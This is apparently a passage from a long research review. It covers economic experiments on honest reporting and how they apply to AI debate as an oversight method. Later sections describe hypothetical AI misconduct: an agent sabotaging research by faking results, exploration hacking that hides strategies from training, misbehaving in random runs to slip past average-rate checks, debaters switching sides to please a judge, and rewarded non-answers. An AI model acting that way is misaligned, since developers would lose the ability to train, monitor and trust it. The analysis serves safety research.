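Telling people that honesty pays best, without giving them the numbers, produced the most accurate reports in the Pittsburgh experiment, but Danz and colleagues were uneasy about this remedy. The participants couldn't see how the rule determined their payments, so its details can't explain their honesty. They would presumably have answered the same way under any other rule, even a bad one, if they had believed the advice. Only one person in the group asked to see the details afterwards. People may also learn how the rule works over time, since false reports in the feedback group rose as participants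 saw their results.

Healy prefers to elicit beliefs with a list of choices. In each of 100 rows, a judge chooses between a bet that pays $8 if the answer is correct and a lottery that pays $8 with a stated probability, from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter then picks a row at random and pays her according to her choice in that row. If she believes the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, she should take the bet in the first 59 rows and the lottery from row 61 on. If she chooses as though she believed 80%, she will take the bet in row 70, where she thinks the bet has a 60% chance of paying and the lottery has a 70% chance. She can see that the lottery is better there without combining any probabilities.

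The list also has drawbacks. On average, a misreport costs half as much as under the binarized rule, so a ten-point error costs 4 cents on an $8 prize. Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that a related method also made people less accurate than simply asking them, though by less than the binarized rule did. People may also prefer one side of the list. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, found that people overstated their confidence in their own performance by 18% under a method of this kind, because they would rather bet on themselves than on a lottery. A debater might overstate her chance of winning for the same reason.

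Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. Instead of stating a probability, a judge could name the answer she thinks more likely and win $8 if she is right. If she is 80% sure, naming the other answer cuts her chance of winning from 80% to 20%, an expected loss of $4.80, compared with 8 cents for misstating a probability by ten points. She also can't hedge. The experimenter can no longer tell a judge who is 55% sure from one who is 95% sure, but could recover some of that information by asking whether her confidence is above a cutoff. A coarse question is probably enough for a verdict, but it suits prover-estimator debate less well, because Bob's errors there may be only a few percentage points.

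### Scoring people when nobody knows the truth

A scoring rule can pay people only if the true answer is known, but it may stay unknown in the cases researchers designed oversight games for. Peer prediction instead pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. The idea is that honest and informative answers are more useful for predicting what others will say (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*). That paper applies peer prediction to language models, but economists developed it for people.

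Suppose Ana and Ben separately review the same piece of work. The work has a 90% chance of being sound, and each reviewer judges it correctly 80% of the time. Paying them $10 for giving the same verdict would not make them honest. If Ana sees a flaw, there is still a 62% chance that Ben sees none, so she is more likely to be paid if she says "sound".

Peer prediction solves this with a scoring rule. The chance that Ben saw no flaw is 78% if Ana saw none and 62% if she saw one. The organiser therefore converts Ana's report into a probability that Ben will say "sound", using 78% if she says "sound" and 62% if she says "flawed". The organiser then scores that prediction against what Ben says, using the binarized rule and a $10 prize. If Ben is honest, the prediction matches Ana's true belief only when she is honest too.

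Ana's average winnings are then:

| | Ben tells the truth | Ben always says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells the truth | $8.13 | $9.27 |
| Ana always says "sound" | $8.06 | $9.53 |

If Ben tells the truth, Ana does best by telling the truth too, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium. But if Ben always says "sound", Ana does best by always saying "sound" too, which she can do without looking at the work. This second equilibrium pays each of them $1.40 more than the honest one, and the organiser learns nothing from their reports.

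The honest equilibrium is also fragile. If Ana trusts Ben to be honest, reviewing the work earns her only 7 cents more on average than approving it unread. If a review takes a dollar's worth of her time, the prize would have to be about $136 to make reviewing worthwhile. The organiser and the reviewers must also agree on the odds that work is sound. If Ana believes that 97% of work is sound, she puts a 73% chance on Ben saying "sound" even after she has seen a flaw. That is closer to 78% than to 62%, so she does better by lying.

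The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know these odds. The organiser asks many people for their own answer and for a prediction of what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share, and a separate scoring rule rewards accurate predictions.

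Suppose a large group of honest reviewers has the same abilities and faces the same odds as Ana and Ben. Those who see a flaw predict that 38% of the others will report one, and the rest predict 22%. If the work is flawed, 80% report a flaw, while the average prediction is about 34%, so "flawed" scores ln(0.80 / 0.34) ≈ 0.85. If the work is sound, 20% report a flaw, while the average prediction is about 24%, so "flawed" scores −0.19. A reviewer who has seen a flaw thinks there is a 31% chance that the work is flawed, so she expects to score 0.13 if she truthfully says "flawed" and −0.31 if she says "sound".

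If reviewers collude by all saying "sound" and predicting that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero, which is less than honesty earns on this part of the score. But this argument assumes that the reviewers share the same view of the odds and that nearly everybody else is honest, and few respondents would find any of it obvious.

### Which equilibrium people reach

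*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, 2014) describes a controlled online test of peer prediction. Players privately received one of two kinds of candy and reported which kind it was. Their payment depended on how their reports compared with other players' reports. The same people played together repeatedly, so they could settle on a common strategy. The researchers used a statistical model to infer the players' strategies from their reports.

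When Gao and colleagues paid players using peer prediction, many coordinated on uninformative reports, and honesty didn't emerge as the natural thing to agree on. This happened even when the researchers removed some of the uninformative equilibria or made them less attractive. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. The researchers concluded that peer prediction payments may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than being strategic.

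The truth serum did better in a survey. Weaver and Prelec, in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), asked people which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. People paid according to the serum claimed to recognise fewer of the nonexistent items than people in control groups, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. The serum also worked better than a solemn oath to tell the truth. Some participants were paid this way without any explanation, and they claimed to recognise fewer nonexistent items as the survey went on.

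The two experiments' settings were too different to show that the Bayesian truth serum is the better method. Gao and colleagues' players met repeatedly and could discover a profitable strategy together, while Weaver and Prelec's respondents answered a survey and had no similar opportunity to coordinate. Judges who review the same kind of work every day are in some ways closer to Gao and colleagues' players, especially if most of the work is sound and the judges soon notice that answering "sound" is rewarded.

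### When it helps to know the incentives

Information about incentives seems to help when it corrects a mistake about which strategy earns the most. Gonczarowski and colleagues' short menu description corrected such a mistake in the matching experiment, and the calculator probably did so under the scoring rule. Information does harm when it draws attention to a trade that looks better than it is, such as giving up five points to gain fifteen. The full numbers were accurate, but people had to work out what they implied.

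In peer prediction, a better understanding of the payments can make players less honest. Players who settle on reporting "sound" whatever they believe have understood the game correctly, because the shared lie pays them more than the truth. Clearer instructions would only help them find that lie sooner, so the organiser has to change the payments.

Ana's ten-dollar debate could go wrong in either way, depending on q. An experimenter could separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the arithmetic by telling one group the honest win rate and another only which answer earned more on average. If the second group followed the incentive more closely, both when honesty earns more and when lying does, the first group probably had trouble with the arithmetic.

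## Do informed advocates tell the truth to someone who knows less?

Scoring rules and peer prediction pay for a report by formula. A debater reports to a person who decides whether to believe her, and her pay depends on what that person does. Economists have run many experiments on this situation, usually letting the informed players choose what to say. These players tell the truth more often than would maximise their earnings, but they hide unfavourable facts when they can stay silent. Competition between two informed players helps the listener in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

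### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if nobody can verify it and it affects the players' earnings only through what the listener does. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much the listener can learn from such a message when the sender and the listener want different things.

Suppose a builder knows how much a client should spend on repairs, while the client knows only that any amount from $0 to $100,000 is equally likely to be right. The builder wants her to spend $10,000 more than she should. If she believed whatever he said, he would add $10,000 to the true figure. If she expected this and subtracted $10,000, he would add $20,000, and so on, so she can't take an exact figure from him at face value.

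A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose he says only whether the job is small (under $30,000) or large, and she spends the midpoint of that range, either $15,000 or $65,000. If the right amount is $30,000, he would like her to spend $40,000, which is equally far from both. If the right amount is lower, he prefers her to hear "small", and if it is higher, "large", so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of $10,000, he can't credibly convey more than these two categories, and with a bias of $25,000 or more, he can't credibly convey anything.

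A debater is more biased than the builder, because she wants the judge to pick her answer whatever the truth is. In theory, a rational judge learns nothing from her bare assertions, so she can persuade the judge only with evidence or arguments that the judge can check.

In the laboratory, cheap talk works better than theory predicts. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) summarises the earlier experiments with one sender. Senders revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they told the truth more often than it predicts, and listeners believed them more readily. Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006) is one of the best-known of these experiments.

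Cai and Wang suggested that players think only a few steps ahead. A builder who always adds exactly $10,000 to the true figure is not honest, but a client who knows his habit can subtract it. So a message can be more informative than the theory predicts even if the sender is no more honest. To find out whether people dislike lying, experimenters need a game in which lying clearly pays.

### What people give up to avoid lying

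Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, showed one student, the sender, two ways of dividing money with a stranger. The stranger chose between them without knowing the amounts and had only the sender's message about which one would earn the stranger more. In a comparison game, other students chose between the same kinds of division themselves, so they could take the larger share without lying.

| Sender's gain if the lie works | Stranger's loss | Senders who lied | Students who took the money when no lie was needed |
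|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In the three versions, 64%, 83% and 48% of senders told the truth, although lying would have earned them more on average. About 78% of the strangers followed the message, so a lie raised a sender's average earnings by 56 cents when she could gain $1 (0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56), and by $5.60 when she could gain $10. A sender who cared only about money and expected strangers to behave this way would have lied every time.

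Debaters who chose their own sides might also hold back from lying, which would make the rules of debate look better than they are. Gneezy's senders held back partly out of kindness, since more than half of the students refused to take $1 at a cost of $10 to a stranger even when they could do it without lying. Debaters who don't think a wrong verdict hurts anyone might lie more than those senders did.

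*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private and gets paid according to the number she reports. Nobody can tell whether she lied, but too many high numbers across a group show that some people did. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid its number in dollars, people would earn an average of $3.50 by reporting honestly and $6 by always reporting a six, so giving up three quarters of the difference would mean earning about $4.13.

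Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want to be honest and to look honest. Both motives are probably weaker when an experimenter assigns the sides of a debate, because everyone knows that somebody had to defend the wrong answer. Experiments with assigned sides may therefore give a better estimate of how well lying works.

The evidence on whether higher stakes increase lying is mixed. In Abeler and colleagues' data, larger payments made little difference to how much people lied. In Gneezy's game, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 while keeping the stranger's loss at $10 increased lying from 17% to 52%. The die-rolling experiments in Abeler and colleagues' data usually have no identifiable victim, which may explain some of the difference.

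Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026) registered a new test, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, in April 2026. They planned to have 1,250 people roll a die online. Four groups would be offered $1 or $10, either real or hypothetical, for reporting a five, and a fifth group would receive no incentive. Honest players should report a five one time in six. The registration contains no results, and with 250 people in each group, the study could easily miss an effect of stakes if that effect is smaller than about 12 percentage points.

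### Facts that can be hidden but not faked

In some situations, people can withhold information but can't falsify it. Suppose inspectors grade restaurants from 1 to 5, with every grade equally common, and each restaurant decides whether to display its grade. If none did, customers would assume an average grade of 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would gain by displaying theirs. The remaining grades average 2, so restaurants with a 3 would display theirs too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 would do the same. Only restaurants with a 1 have nothing to gain from displaying their grade, so customers can infer that a missing grade is a 1.

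*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning with a similar game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the listener or stay silent. The listener then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the listener earned more when it was closer to the number.

Senders showed high numbers and tended to hide low ones. Many listeners weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. The senders had largely foreseen this. For example, if listeners respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender with a 1 or a 2 does better by hiding it. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so listeners overestimate them by one point on average.

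In the debates about short stories, quotations were verified, so a debater could leave out a damaging passage but couldn't invent a helpful one. An opponent who knows about the missing passage can quote it, so the judge doesn't have to draw conclusions from the debater's silence. Debate has this advantage even if neither player is honest.

In its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda, UK AISI asks whether restricting the form of a message could get more information from an AI system that is trying to deceive people. Verified quotations are one such restriction. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that quotations would work less well if the judge has to notice what was left out.

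### Two advisers with different biases

Two biased advisers can sometimes reveal what neither would reveal alone. Suppose a town must choose a new road's length and width. A haulage company wants the road too wide but agrees with the town about its length. A landowner wants it too long but agrees with the town about its width. If the town follows the company on length and the landowner on width, neither has a reason to lie, because each influences only the decision on which it agrees with the town. The economist Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a more complicated version of this method works for almost any two biases, as long as they point in different directions.

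Vespa and Wilson tested whether informed advocates tell the truth with 249 students at New York University. In each round, two senders saw the correct point on each of two circles and recommended a point on each to a receiver, who then chose one point per circle. Each circle had 360 positions, so there were 129,600 possible combinations. The receiver earned $20 for an exact match and lost $8 for every 45 degrees of error, down to a minimum of $5. Each sender's pay followed the same scale, but was highest when the receiver chose a combination about 60 degrees away from the correct one. The receiver knew the direction of each sender's bias.

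In the simplest version, each sender was unbiased on one circle, as in the road example. In the other versions, the experimenters rotated the biases so that both senders were biased on both circles. In theory, the receiver could still work out the exact truth.

| Senders' biases | Information extracted | Receiver's average pay | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unbiased on one circle | 77% | $15.19 | 23% |
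| Partly rotated | 57% | $11.12 | 0.2% |
| Fully rotated | 40% | $9.28 | 0% |

In the second column, 0% means the receiver earned no more than the $5.86 she would have averaged by ignoring the advice, and 100% means she was always exactly right.

Senders were honest where they had no reason to lie. In the simplest version, one sender's average recommendation was within a degree of the truth on the circle where he was unbiased and 48 degrees off on the other circle. After the rotation, senders mostly still exaggerated in the direction of their biases, but less consistently. This inconsistency accounted for at most half of the lost information.

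Receivers lost much of the rest by treating each circle as a separate problem. Suppose the truth is 100 degrees on both circles. One sender wants the receiver to choose 45 degrees too low on the first circle and 45 degrees too high on the second, and the other wants 45 degrees too high on both. If they exaggerate fully, they recommend 55 and 145 on the first circle, and both recommend 145 on the second, so their agreement there is misleading. The receiver can tell from the 90-degree gap on the first circle that the senders exaggerated by an average of 45 degrees, and should subtract 45 from 145 on the second. Receivers knew that they should subtract something when both senders were biased the same way, but they didn't use the gap on the other circle to work out how much. Ten extra rounds of practice as a receiver didn't change this substantially.

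In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) used a simpler game with two issues and two possibilities for each. They confirmed that a listener can learn more from two senders than from one. How much she learned depended on whether each sender agreed with her on an issue and on which messages the senders could use. Vespa and Wilson report that the senders also revealed less when one of them could send a message that, combined with the other's, pointed to an impossible answer.

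Debate on a single question helps the judge much less, because the debaters want opposite verdicts and neither shares the judge's interest on any part of the decision. Splitting the question into parts doesn't change this if both debaters still care only about the final verdict.

### Competing experts before jurors

Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins ran an experiment closer to debate in *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008). They had 324 students answer multiple-choice math problems with two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one, but could leave a problem blank. Some worked alone, while the others acted as jurors and heard from two experts before answering. The experts were fellow students who had seen the correct answer.

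One expert gained 50 cents for each juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who didn't. The other expert's payments were the reverse. With the usual 11 jurors, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50 per problem. Each expert said "a" or "b" and could lie. The jurors knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which expert gained from correct answers.

In theory, jurors should have ignored both experts, but competition between the experts raised the chance of a correct answer by about 14 percentage points compared with jurors working alone. The 95% interval ran from just below zero to 28 points, and competition didn't significantly increase the jurors' earnings. Boudreau and McCubbins describe competition as enough on its own to improve decisions, but these results support that only weakly.

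The benefit came almost entirely from cases in which both experts told the truth, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 percentage points. Jurors seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were both honest. That assumption was nearly always right, because both experts lied in only two cases. But agreement was this reliable only because one expert earned money when jurors were correct. In Ana's debate, both players can profit by lying, so the judge can't rely on agreement in the same way.

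A supervisor who doesn't know the answer couldn't pay an expert this way, so the experiment is better evidence about how jurors deal with conflicting advice than about whether the rules of debate would make both players honest.

### Penalties and checks

Boudreau and McCubbins then added penalties, checks or an exchange of arguments. A penalty applied to every lie. A check replaced any false statement with the correct answer before jurors heard it, and in some versions the expert also paid a fine if the check caught her lying. The table combines their results with the estimated earnings from *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009). A problem counts as hard if fewer than half of the students working alone solved it.

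| Added rule | Truthful statements, compared with no added rule | Correct answers, compared with working alone | Juror's earnings, easy problem | Juror's earnings, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +14 points | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| $1 penalty | +41 points | +51 points | 44 cents | 36 cents |
| $5 penalty | +45 points | +50 points | 50 cents | 34 cents |
| $15 penalty | +44 points | +56 points | 53 cents | 40 cents |
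| 50% chance of a check | +5 points | +23 points | 50 cents | −9 cents |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine | +41 points | +46 points | 35 cents | 43 cents |
| Certain check | +22 points | +54 points | 45 cents | 38 cents |
| Certain check, $1 fine | +46 points | +58 points | 53 cents | 42 cents |
| Exchange of arguments | −11 points | +44 points | 45 cents | 12 cents |

Students working alone earned 29 cents on an easy problem and 2 cents on a hard one. The earnings are estimates from a statistical model, so some exceed the 50-cent maximum a juror could earn. In the second column, changes smaller than 30 points are not statistically significant.

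The 2008 paper reports changes in truthfulness but not the rates themselves. If a guaranteed check with a $1 fine raised the chance of a truthful statement by 46 points, the chance under competition alone can't have been above 54%. Boudreau and McCubbins also say that one expert typically told the truth and the other lied, which fits a rate of about half.

The $15 penalty makes honesty a dominant strategy even for the expert who profits from jurors' mistakes. If she lies and fools everyone, she earns $5.50 but pays $15, a net loss of $9.50. She can lose at most $5.50 by telling the truth.

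The $1 penalty still leaves the expert with a reason to lie on many problems. She gains 50 cents instead of losing 50 cents for each juror she turns from a correct answer to a wrong one, so lying pays whenever she expects to mislead more than one juror this way. Yet the $1 penalty increased truthfulness by almost as much as the $15 penalty. Some experts may have expected to fool hardly anyone, or the penalty may have reminded them that lying is wrong. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the two penalties work equally well, since the 95% interval for the $1 penalty's effect runs from 15 to 67 points.

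A check without a fine gives an expert little reason to stop lying. If she is caught, jurors hear the truth, just as they would have if she had been honest, and if she isn't, her lie may work. Experts did not become significantly more truthful with either a 50% chance of a check or a guaranteed one. The guaranteed check still helped jurors a lot, because it removed every lie before they heard it.

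Adding a $1 fine to the 50% check increased truthful statements by 41 points, the same as the $1 penalty for every lie. This makes sense because the check halves both the average fine and the average profit from lying. An expert who misleads two jurors expects to gain $1 and pay 50 cents under the check, compared with $2 and $1 under the penalty. In both cases, she needs to mislead more than one juror to profit.

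Random checks with fines are easier to apply to real oversight than a penalty for every lie, because the supervisor needs to establish the truth only some of the time. If a supervisor could check only one statement in ten, a liar would keep 90% of the profit on average. To cancel that gain, the fine would have to be $9 for each juror misled (0.9 × $1 = 0.1 × $9). But no fine would help on questions that nobody can check.

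Boudreau and McCubbins cite an earlier experiment of Boudreau's in which jurors answered only 83% of problems correctly, even though they heard one expert whose statement was guaranteed to be true. After the later experiment, participants who had behaved oddly said they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. Such behavior limits how often any honest strategy can win.

### Arguments and the jurors' own skill

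The version in which experts exchange arguments most resembles debate. Each expert had up to three turns to recommend an answer and give a reason, which she either chose from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or wrote herself. Jurors then read the whole transcript. In this version, the expert who profited from jurors' mistakes always lied, and the other always told the truth. Having to argue didn't make anyone more honest, but jurors were much more accurate than students working alone.

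Arguments raised jurors' earnings on easy problems but not on hard ones. On easy problems, jurors earned 45 cents with arguments and 25 cents with bare statements. On hard problems, they earned 12 cents with arguments and 13 cents without. If nobody left a problem blank, 12 cents corresponds to 62% correct answers and 45 cents to 95%. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that arguments about hard problems were too difficult to follow or turned into mutual accusations of lying.

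They also compared jurors who scored above and below average on a standard mathematics test. Under competition alone, the stronger jurors earned 19 cents per problem and the weaker ones 7 cents. With the $15 penalty, the stronger jurors earned 36 cents and the weaker ones 35 cents. Jurors no longer had to work out who was lying, so their own skill mattered less.

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging arguments closes this gap too, but the evidence is weak. When experts had to pay $1 for each turn, the stronger jurors earned 35 cents and the weaker ones 24 cents. This 11-cent gap isn't statistically significant, but it is almost as large as the original 12 cents, and its 95% interval runs from −2 to 24 cents, so the gap may not have changed at all.

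Research on realistic mock trials gives further reason to doubt that jurors can use opposing experts well. *Expert Evidence*, a research summary on the psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, reports that cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed methods. It adds that when a second expert points out the flaws, jurors tend to become more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without getting better at telling good research from bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is slightly more positive, saying that cross-examination and opposing experts both sometimes help. These studies concern bad science rather than deliberate lies, but a debate judge faces a similar task when both sides sound competent.

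### Letting the judge investigate

In an adversarial legal procedure, the two sides question each other and decide what evidence to present. Many legal systems instead use an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge does most of the questioning. This matters for oversight because a supervisor could let two AI systems question each other or question them herself.

Block, Parker and two colleagues compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures in the laboratory in 2000. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered more when only one side knew the hidden fact, and the adversarial procedure did better when the other side had some idea of what to look for. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) separately examines the proceedings in which the decisive facts never came out, because in theory judges should respond differently to silence under the two procedures.

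The opponent's knowledge mattered in a similar way in OpenAI's physics debates, where obfuscated arguments were hard to answer.

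## Do findings about human players carry over to AI players?

Most of the players so far have been people, who bring habits unrelated to the game's rules. Gneezy's senders gave up money rather than lie, and some of Boudreau and McCubbins's participants made odd choices because they were bored. People also stop after a few dozen rounds, so Kagel and Levin's bidders could go on overbidding without noticing the cost.

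Developers can have language models play far more games than any person could, so small advantages matter more. Suppose the honest side wins 49.5% of debates between a right and a wrong answer. A person could debate for years without being able to tell this from even odds. Over 100,000 debates, chance typically moves the win rate by only about 0.16 percentage points (0.5 / √100,000), so a shortfall of half a point would stand out. Training that rewards winning could then slowly push a model towards lying, or towards the truth if the honest side won 50.5% of debates instead.

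Models also have a counterpart to conscience, because developers tune chatbots to be honest, among other things, before anyone enters them in a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that these chatbots can still defend positions they don't otherwise hold, without any special training in dishonesty. If a chatbot tells the truth in a short test, it may do so because of its earlier tuning and not the rules of the game, and further training to win debates could gradually undo that tuning.

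### What training would have to achieve

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this case, an AI agent does research for an AI company in an offline datacentre. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

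The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share small.
4. Errors that rare can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about debate address the second claim. Experiments with human judges are also relevant to it, because it assumes that judges mostly reward correct answers. Experiments with human debaters cannot support the first claim, which is about how training has affected one particular system.

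For that claim to be true, there must be good players that a real computer can run, training must have settled down, and it must have settled at the honest equilibrium. The sketch treats exploration hacking as the main threat to the last condition. A model hacks exploration if it avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces that strategy. For example, if Bob could refute a certain kind of lie but never does, Alice keeps winning with it, the scores stop changing, and the developer may conclude that training has finished.

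One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. The sketch offers several such ideas but concedes that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and it concludes that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques. Human debaters can also miss good strategies, as Michael and colleagues acknowledged, but they have no comparable reason to hide them.

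The fourth claim requires more than a low average error rate. Suppose sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, of which 1% are bad on average. If the errors are independent, only about 0.3% of runs contain 20 or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in half of its runs and takes 20 bad actions in each of the others also has an error rate of 1%. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for one run to coordinate with the next, but this agent doesn't need to coordinate, because it could decide at random at the start of each run whether to misbehave. The developer would therefore have to limit the errors in any single run, just as Ana's average q had to be checked question by question.

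### Which side models choose to defend

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate, in which one AI debater picks the answer it will defend and the other has to oppose it. Their experiment still doesn't test whether players choose honesty. As Carro and colleagues explain, Kenton's team gave the model only the question, without telling it what its choice was for. A model that picks the correct answer under those conditions may simply know it, and it hasn't turned down a lie that it expected to win.

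The share of correct answers also doesn't measure honesty in later experiments where a model writes its own answer and then defends it. It would do so only if the model knew the truth and had something to gain by lying. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that its stronger models' answers were right between 55% and 78% of the time. The models had no reason to lie, so the wrong answers were presumably mistakes.

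In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates through self-play, in which a model practises against itself, and reported that judges became more accurate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this among the experiments where debaters had information that the judge lacked. The result suggests that training debaters to win can help judges reach the truth when there is such a gap in information. It doesn't show which side the trained models would have chosen to argue.

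The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues is closer to Ana's choice. They put 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and again in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated each model's usual answer as its belief.

They then told a model that its goal was to convince a judge, described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's belief, and asked which side it wanted to defend. In one case, the model had put professional duty above revenge, and the supposed judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models rarely switched sides without such a description, but switched much more often with one. The two GPT models switched more in debate, and the other two switched more in consultancy,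 which has no opponent.

A debater who abandons its belief to please the judge isn't playing honestly. Still, the result isn't entirely discouraging for designers of oversight games, because the models moved towards the side they could expect to win, and rules under which the truth usually wins might move them back. Someone who saw only the choices the models made without the description would have overestimated how firmly they held to their beliefs.

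But the models may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. Their instructions were to act as expert debaters and try to win, which is like telling a student to argue a case. A model's consistent answer to a moral dilemma is also weaker evidence of belief than its answer to a factual question, and Carro and colleagues describe their method of measuring beliefs as relatively weak.

In the debates, every model was more persuasive when it argued for its own belief. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own beliefs could also explain it. Although the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and had no invented personality, it tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing. Its verdicts on a question agreed 84.5% of the time when debaters spoke simultaneously. If the judge shared most of the debaters'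 beliefs, a model arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's too.

A second comparison fits this explanation better. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments written by another model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. So sincerity doesn't seem to have improved the arguments, at least as rated by another AI model. Looking only at questions on which the debater and the judge disagreed would help separate the two explanations.

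### Players that failed to learn the game

Guan and Hou tried to train both players in prover-estimator debate, a game in which Alice splits up a claim and Bob puts a probability on each part. They used questions about long stories and started with a one-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. In each training round, they ran three debates on every question in a batch and adjusted Bob's probabilities towards the verdicts of a much stronger model. They updated Alice only every fifth round so that Bob had time to adapt to her.

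According to Guan and Hou's abstract, the players converged on degenerate strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information. But the measurements don't show Alice learning to exploit Bob. If she had, her average reward would have risen during training, but it stayed mostly below zero, and her behaviour hardly changed. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and almost all of Bob's probabilities were near 50%.

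Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not a matter of scale, but the limitations they list make this hard to accept. They kept the debates shallow, built no test with deliberately hidden flaws, and could barely run larger models, since an eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds. The stronger model's verdicts were also noisy, and a player that can't tell which of its moves earned the reward will learn nothing from the incentives, however good they are.

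Weak feedback also kept Kagel and Levin's bidders from learning, and AI players can face the same problem. An AI player could learn of a half-point advantage from the 100,000 debates in the earlier example only if the verdicts depended on the debaters' choices and the player understood the game well enough to make coherent moves.

An accident in the experiment shows how training can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with honesty. In a trial run without training, Bob sometimes appeared to make perfect predictions because the program recorded an error of zero when he gave no valid probability. A person might mention such a fault to the experimenter. If developers rewarded a model for low recorded error, its best strategy would be to stop answering.

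### When a judge can use a critic

In the 2024 debates with AI judges, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. In 2025, the safety-case sketch still reported that the benefit hadn't carried over to such tasks, though this has partly changed with newer models.

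In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one model proposes a solution, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The table gives the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages its performance on right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions were right, a judge that approved every solution would be accurate 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

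| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
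| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

A single critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points (on a scale of 100) over the solution alone in four of the eight rows, and made little difference in the other four. The choice of comparison matters here as much as it did with human judges. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better after a debate than after hearing the proposer defend its own solution, but only because the defence had misled it. It did just as well with the solution alone as it did after a debate.

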